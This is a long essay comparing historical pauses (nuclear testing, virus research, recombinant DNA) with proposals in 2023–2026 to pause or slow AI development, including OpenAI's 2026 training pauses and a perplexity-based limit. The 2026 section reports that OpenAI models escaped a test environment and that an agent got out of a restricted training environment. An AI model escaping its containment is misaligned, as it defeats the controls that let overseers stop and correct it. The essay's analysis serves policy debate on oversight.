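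The three countries spent those years negotiating a permanent ban, and they disagreed mainly over how to detect cheating. Experts from both sides had agreed in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. American scientists then reported that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. They had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years. The Americans first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

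The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. The United States had first suggested a partial ban of this kind in 1959, during the moratorium.

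The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric nuclear tests by the countries that had done the most of them, although France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. This was a gain for public health, since a later US government study tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, and testing continued underground.

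### The 2023 letter on AI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and governments were to impose it if the developers did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also argued on democratic grounds that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

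The open letter calling for a pause in AI development eventually had more than 31,000 signatures. The Decoder lists Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. Some researchers at Google DeepMind signed, but hardly any of the signatories could have ordered a leading laboratory to stop.

Skidelsky (2023), in *FrankenTech*, wondered whether the technology leaders who signed were sincere or "merely jockeying for position". Musk was reportedly already working on a competitor to OpenAI. Skidelsky also doubted that they could grasp the ethical implications of what they were building, and thought it unclear what a pause would mean in practice. His suspicion of Musk was reasonable, and Musk announced his company xAI that July. But Musk's behavior is weak evidence about the other signatories' motives, and his self-interest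 would not make the argument for a pause wrong.

In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) attributed the signatures to "mass hysteria". They considered the chance of AI causing human extinction low, citing forecasts of 0.38 per cent by superforecasters and 3 per cent by AI experts. But even a 0.38 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. It is not hysterical to want a six-month delay in response to that risk, though a delay could be a poor way to reduce it.

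No leading laboratory announced a pause in the following six months. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, but these were generally weaker than GPT-4 and so did not clearly go against the letter. That month seven companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a commitment to have their systems tested for security before release.

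Outsiders could not check Altman's statement, because the letter asked for verification without explaining how it would work. A model's power is also hard to predict before training. Virologists had raised a similar objection to rules about what an experiment might "reasonably" produce. Epstein answered that a regulator has to predict, because it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have started.

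### Whether pauses work

| Pause | Who called it | What stopped | Who had to comply | Ways to check | Decided meanwhile | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading researchers | Two types of experiment | A small field, worldwide | Colleagues and funders | Levels of containment | A conference agreed to resume most work |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Making H5N1 more transmissible | A small field, worldwide | Colleagues and funders | Full publication; draft US funding rules | The researchers ended it |
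| US virus funding, 2014–17 | White House | Federal money for some experiments | Federally funded laboratories | Grant reviews, with disputed definitions | Outside review of each proposal | Health department adopted new rules |
| US virus research, 2025 onwards | President Trump | 40 projects | Federally funded laboratories | Grant reviews | Funding ban on seven kinds of experiment | Projects still suspended in September 2026 |
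| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments | All their tests | Three countries | Remote detection, weaker underground | No treaty, but a proposal for a partial ban | Soviet Union resumed; partial treaty in 1963 |
| 2023 AI letter | A non-profit and its signatories | Nothing | A few AI developers | None agreed | No shared safety rules | It never began |

People who say that pauses work usually cite Asilomar. The table partly supports them, in that work stopped whenever the people calling for the pause controlled the work or its funding. Few signatories of the 2023 letter had that control. The small number of companies involved was not enough to bring about a pause, although three hostile governments had stopped together in 1958.

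But stopping work is a low standard for success. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than feared, so that pause probably prevented no disaster. Nobody knows whether the virus pauses prevented one. Nuclear testing is the only case in which people reduced a harm that had already begun, mainly through the treaty.

The opposite conclusion, that pauses fail, relies heavily on the nuclear moratorium and the 2023 letter. The letter shows how hard it is to persuade competitors to stop, but no pause followed, so it can't show what one would have achieved. The moratorium collapsed, and the bursts of testing before and after it suggest that a pause can shift some activity to other dates instead of preventing it. AI companies could likewise rush to train models before a pause began. But the nuclear negotiators also agreed on a ban narrow enough for compliance to be checked, and it outlasted the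 moratorium by decades.

Pauses also tend to last longer than planned. The flu researchers planned to pause for 60 days and stopped for a year, and Eisenhower's one-year pause lasted nearly three. The recombinant DNA pause kept to its timetable, probably because its organisers called for a meeting and asked for a specific decision. The US government took more than three years to decide how to fund a small number of virus experiments, so six months was very little time to write and enforce safety rules for the whole AI industry.

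These pauses all addressed the early side of Collingridge's dilemma, since they stopped experiments and weapons tests that few people relied on in daily life. In 1974, for example, no diabetic needed insulin from engineered bacteria. The 2023 letter also concerned future systems and did not cover those already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Such a pause could give people time before they came to depend on more capable machines, but it would not help them take back decisions they had already delegated, such as loan approvals at a bank that no longer had anyone able to judge a loan.

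## Proposals to pause or slow AI in 2025 and 2026

No leading laboratory paused after the 2023 letter. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and the heads of several competing companies supported a slowdown. Most proposals from campaigners and researchers would stop companies from developing stronger systems or particular abilities, such as AI that improves itself, while only a few would stop people from handing decisions to machines.

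### What the proposals would stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement did not specify a fixed length for the ban, who would enforce it, or who would decide when scientists had agreed. A year later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

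*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how governments might enforce such a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to catch violations. People could keep using current AI systems, and development could resume once it no longer carried risks such as human extinction.

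Other proposals concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then does the same, with less and less human involvement. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to halt development of recursive self-improvement immediately, license AI companies, and bar those that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, did not say what would end the halt. The halt's scope is also unclear. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would stop much of what AI companies do now. A ban on only unsupervised research might stop very little, because a company could employ someone to approve everything without reading it.

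Some proposals would limit which decisions AI can make. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and supported by more than 300 prominent people, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples of what to prohibit included handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. At a New York forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials called for talks to begin that November on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Unlike a pause, such a treaty would set a lasting rule, with no condition for resuming.

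The best precedent for pausing AI in public services is a 2021 proposal by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. She called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threatened human rights, until adequate safeguards existed. Her moratorium could have covered the Dutch childcare benefits model, which a ban on superintelligence would not have affected.

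### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 29 July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders issued an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. Some of OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman thought companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

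In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause mainly to the escape and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI also suspended research in which its strongest models could run code or use the internet. Some of this work soon resumed under tighter controls, but much of the work with Astra had to wait until it met new requirements, such as network isolation and simulated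 attacks.

That month, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within a month, however, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made commitments that the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discussed as a proposed slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders also called for a pause in September. Altman's proposal was milder. Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

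The UN General Assembly opened its high-level meetings later that month, and on 21 September a group of leaders published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed certain thresholds. They did not ask for a pause. The Future of Life Institute counted 22 countries behind the statement, but the 22 signatories listed on the Finnish president's page represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States and China did not sign.

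The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards. OpenAI was then in its second pause. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another agent got out of a restricted training environment. It now trains them without live internet access.

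In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded to the leaders' statement by asking for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. His impatience is understandable, since the leaders asked for standards and institutions that would take years to build. OpenAI's pauses took effect quickly, but the company alone decided what to stop and when to restart.

### A limit based on how well models predict text

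In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that could form the basis of shared limits. Log-perplexity, also called loss, records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning:

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

The text consists of $N$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token at position $i$. Better models have lower values. At 0.7, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

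Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

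On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

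The measure has technical problems too. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their log-perplexities. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of $-\ln p_i$ is 70 for both. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their log-perplexities are 0.7 and 0.5. Companies could avoid this by dividing the sum by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to test their models on the same text.

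A more serious problem is that models can improve without predicting text any better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those whose underlying models had the same perplexity, general ability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, a cap would at best make a year's progress take about two years. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if the cap made companies put all their effort into other kinds of training.

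Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among others, which seems about right.

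| Proposal or pause | What stops | Trigger | Duration | Enforcer | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None, applies at once | Open-ended | Not named | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Progress towards superintelligence | States join the agreement | Open-ended | Member states | Development no longer carries the risks |
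| Aguirre, September 2026 | The most dangerous abilities, such as recursive self-improvement | None, applies at once | Open-ended | Each government | Not stated |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training and research | An incident and signs of hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for some work | OpenAI | New security requirements |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluating its strongest models | An incident | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | OpenAI's own decision |
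| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Going beyond an agreed limit | A model reaches the limit | Until safeguards are ready | Not named | Proof of enough safeguards |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | Some attacks without human approval | States ratify it | Lasting | Member states | None |
| Bachelet, 2021 | Selling and using some AI systems | Serious threat to human rights | Open-ended | Governments | Adequate safeguards |

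### Time for safety research and public debate

The basic argument for slowing down is that safety research takes time. If researchers need five years to learn how to control a kind of system that companies will build in three, people will lose control of it unless someone slows the companies down or speeds up the research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that anyone who thinks such cases are realistic but opposes any slowdown is in effect planning to die in them. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which a slowdown would restrict, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

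Democratic decisions also take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its rules for many high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. A legislature that works at this speed will often regulate systems that companies have already replaced.

But people have to use the extra time well. Researchers learn much of what they know about AI safety by studying capable models, so a complete halt could stop some of the safety research it was meant to allow time for. For this reason Carlsmith prefers a series of checks to a single long pause. At each stage, developers would have to show that the next one was safe enough before continuing.

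The timing of a pause also matters. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a pause doesn't give people the most time when AI's abilities are most critical, and proposes instead combining adjustable limits on computing power for AI research with a tax on the use of highly capable systems. A pause that comes too early may leave researchers studying models that lack the abilities they worry about. But governments that wait may no longer be able to impose one. *The Closing Window* identifies several ways this could happen, including the spread of AI chips, better algorithms, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Carlsmith proposes building the means to slow AI before anyone knows whether they will be needed, which is a good precaution if those means do little harm themselves.

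### Rivals who do not stop

A company or country that pauses alone may fall behind. OpenAI said that its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious companies don't lose out. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

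Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example, human extinction has a probability of 50 per cent if your country alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60 per cent if a rival does so first, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. He doesn't put values on the other outcomes, so the following ones are only illustrative. Let a surviving world that your country leads be worth 1, one that the rival leads 0.5, one that neither dominates 0.75, and extinction 0. If both race, assume that each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are then:

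| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country goes slowly** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **Your country races** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. An agreement would be much easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that trusted its rival to comply would gain nothing by breaking it.

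The result depends on how much each side fears the other's victory. If a world led by the rival were worth less than about 0.11, and a world that neither side dominated were still worth halfway between the two sides' victories, racing would be better even against a rival who had stopped. A government that sees no extinction risk will also race. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He also criticises advocates of restraint for being unwilling to admit that it might help authoritarian governments catch up.

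The United States and China would have to trust each other for an agreement to last, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that they were moving further apart. Carlsmith thinks it would still be a mistake to assume that they cannot cooperate, because in a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating if the other does too, that assumption can be self-fulfilling.

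### Checking that others have stopped

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to monitor because researchers can improve them in an ordinary office.

Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a paused leader has $C$ times as much computing power as a cheat, and $h$ is the halving time, the cheat catches up after

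$$t=h\log_2 C$$

A cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months to catch up, and one with a hundredth about 53 months. These estimates depend on how long it takes for the computing power needed to halve, which could be 5 to 14 months, so the 27-month figure could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but it could speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably enforce a pause for a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

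Letting development resume raises another difficulty. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any. An international body would employ people from rival countries. If American developers had to show it their methods, they would expect the Chinese government to learn them, and Chinese developers would expect the same of the American government. Forbidding all further development would be simpler, but countries might be less willing to join an agreement that offered them no way to continue.

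### The cost of waiting

If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, every year of delay would mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. In work that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people alive now and concluded that they would usually benefit from a delay of a few years at most. Whether they benefit depends mainly on how fast the danger from AI falls during the delay.

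A simple model shows why. Let $p$ be the chance of disaster if companies build superintelligence today, $d$ the amount by which another year of research would lower it, and $m$ the yearly risk of death that safe superintelligence would remove. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

$$d>\frac{m\,(1-p)}{1-m}$$

Suppose that the risk $p$ is 20 per cent and that a year of research would lower it by one percentage point. With $m$ at 0.75 per cent, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 points, so it is better to wait. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent for $m$, assuming that the average person has 40 years left. That raises the threshold to 2.1 points, so it is better to build immediately. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure is too high, and he also gives great weight to future generations. For them the relevant $m$ is the yearly risk of a permanent disaster without AI, which he puts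 at about 0.1 per cent. That lowers the threshold to 0.08 points and makes a delay of several years much easier to justify.

The model assumes that nothing else improves during the pause. If doctors and scientists could keep using current AI, as Scher and colleagues propose, fewer people would die because of the delay. But other dangers might grow. For example, Carlsmith suggests that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce before defences were ready.

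A pause might also never end. Scientists may not reach a consensus that a technology is safe before anyone has built it. Officials also have reasons to be cautious, because voters can blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a cure they delayed. Carlsmith warns against demanding something close to proof of safety, because waiting has its own risks, and he thinks never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake. An expiry date would force governments to decide again, but also give companies a date to wait for. A pause is easier to undo than most kinds of lock-in, because governments must keep enforcing it. It becomes more dangerous if its enforcers also gain the power to prevent anyone from ending it.

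### Who would have the power to stop AI

Carlsmith worries most about this last possibility. A national regulator that can only approve or refuse new models has fairly limited power, but a worldwide pause might require intrusive surveillance. Countries might also put all advanced development into one joint project or rely on a single country's military to stop everyone else. Whoever controlled that project or military could dominate the rest of the world. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He does not claim to know which course is worse, because unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a few companies or governments.

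If AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they could break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. A safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law Congress wrote does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

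A company can still pause by itself, as OpenAI did. American law also generally lets competitors work together to set some technical standards and to campaign for legislation that would restrict them all. An agreement to stop developing better products would be much riskier legally. OpenAI has nevertheless promised to work with other leading laboratories on shared standards "with or without government support", including standards for when development should slow or stop. Legislation would give such limits a firmer legal basis and leave the decision to officials whom voters can remove.

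### What a pause would do about delegation

A pause in AI development would not stop people from delegating decisions to the systems they already have. OpenAI's customers could keep using its products during both of the company's pauses. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would allow a bank to have existing software take over the last of its staff's loan decisions on the first day.

Delegation might even speed up. Companies that could no longer compete by training stronger models would put more effort into finding new uses for their current ones, and customers would have less reason to wait for the next version. The software could also become more reliable at particular jobs, since Ivanov's figures suggest that a cap on perplexity would leave much room for improvement.

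A pause or slowdown would give supervisors more time to learn each system's weaknesses before a new one replaced it. But they might not stay alert. In the 1992 flight simulation, participants missed more faults when their software's reliability stayed constant.

A pause would probably do the most good where machines are not yet good enough to take over. When lenders used credit scores, Congress kept the judgement it needed to change the lenders' rules. If a pause prevented AI from becoming better than people at setting such rules, legislators and company directors would have less reason to delegate that work too. This could preserve people's ability to change how machines decide individual cases, even as machines took over more of them.

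Governments don't seem to regard delegating decisions to AI as a danger in itself. In November 2026 France, Canada and other countries issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "the adoption of reliable AI systems" among the drivers of economic and social progress. This may well be true, but people are least likely to take decisions back from reliable systems.

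A pause aimed at delegation would have to be quite different. For example, a government could bar public agencies for two years from removing any human override they still have. The national audit office would enforce the rule, and an agency could get an exemption by showing that it could still provide the service without the machine. Ambulance dispatch might need to be exempt from the start, because patients would die if a better system were delayed.

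During either kind of pause, policy makers would need to work out which delegated decisions people must be able to take back, and how quickly. A town can probably wait a month to correct its parking fines, but a family cannot wait that long for money to buy food.

They would also have to decide how much to spend on a fallback for when automated systems are switched off. A benefits agency's software might decide a million claims a year, each of which would take a trained person half an hour. If staff decided 2 per cent of the claims unaided to stay in practice, they would need 10,000 hours, the work of about six full-time employees, which would cost little. But if the agency had to switch the software off, it would need about 300 employees. Six experts could preserve the knowledge and train others, but they could not keep payments going while they did so. The agency would therefore need a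 plan for the first weeks, such as continuing everyone's existing payments and giving new claimants a provisional amount, and it would have to test the plan in advance.

Another decision is who may change the standard a machine follows, and how the people it affects can ask for a change. Appeals alone can't change a bad rule, so legislators might require a public vote on the rule every few years, or whenever an agency wanted to use the system for a new purpose. They would only need to make sure that later voters could choose something else, without settling what the best future for humanity is, as a long reflection would try to do.

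Finally, they would have to say in advance what evidence would end the pause. For a pause on stronger systems, the evidence might be how well researchers can monitor them. A pause on delegating decisions would need more than that, because people may be able to monitor a machine without being able to replace it. A better test would be to give an agency a new policy and a deadline, and see whether its staff could carry out the policy with the software and then without it. Governments could begin such tests now, without an agreement to pause.
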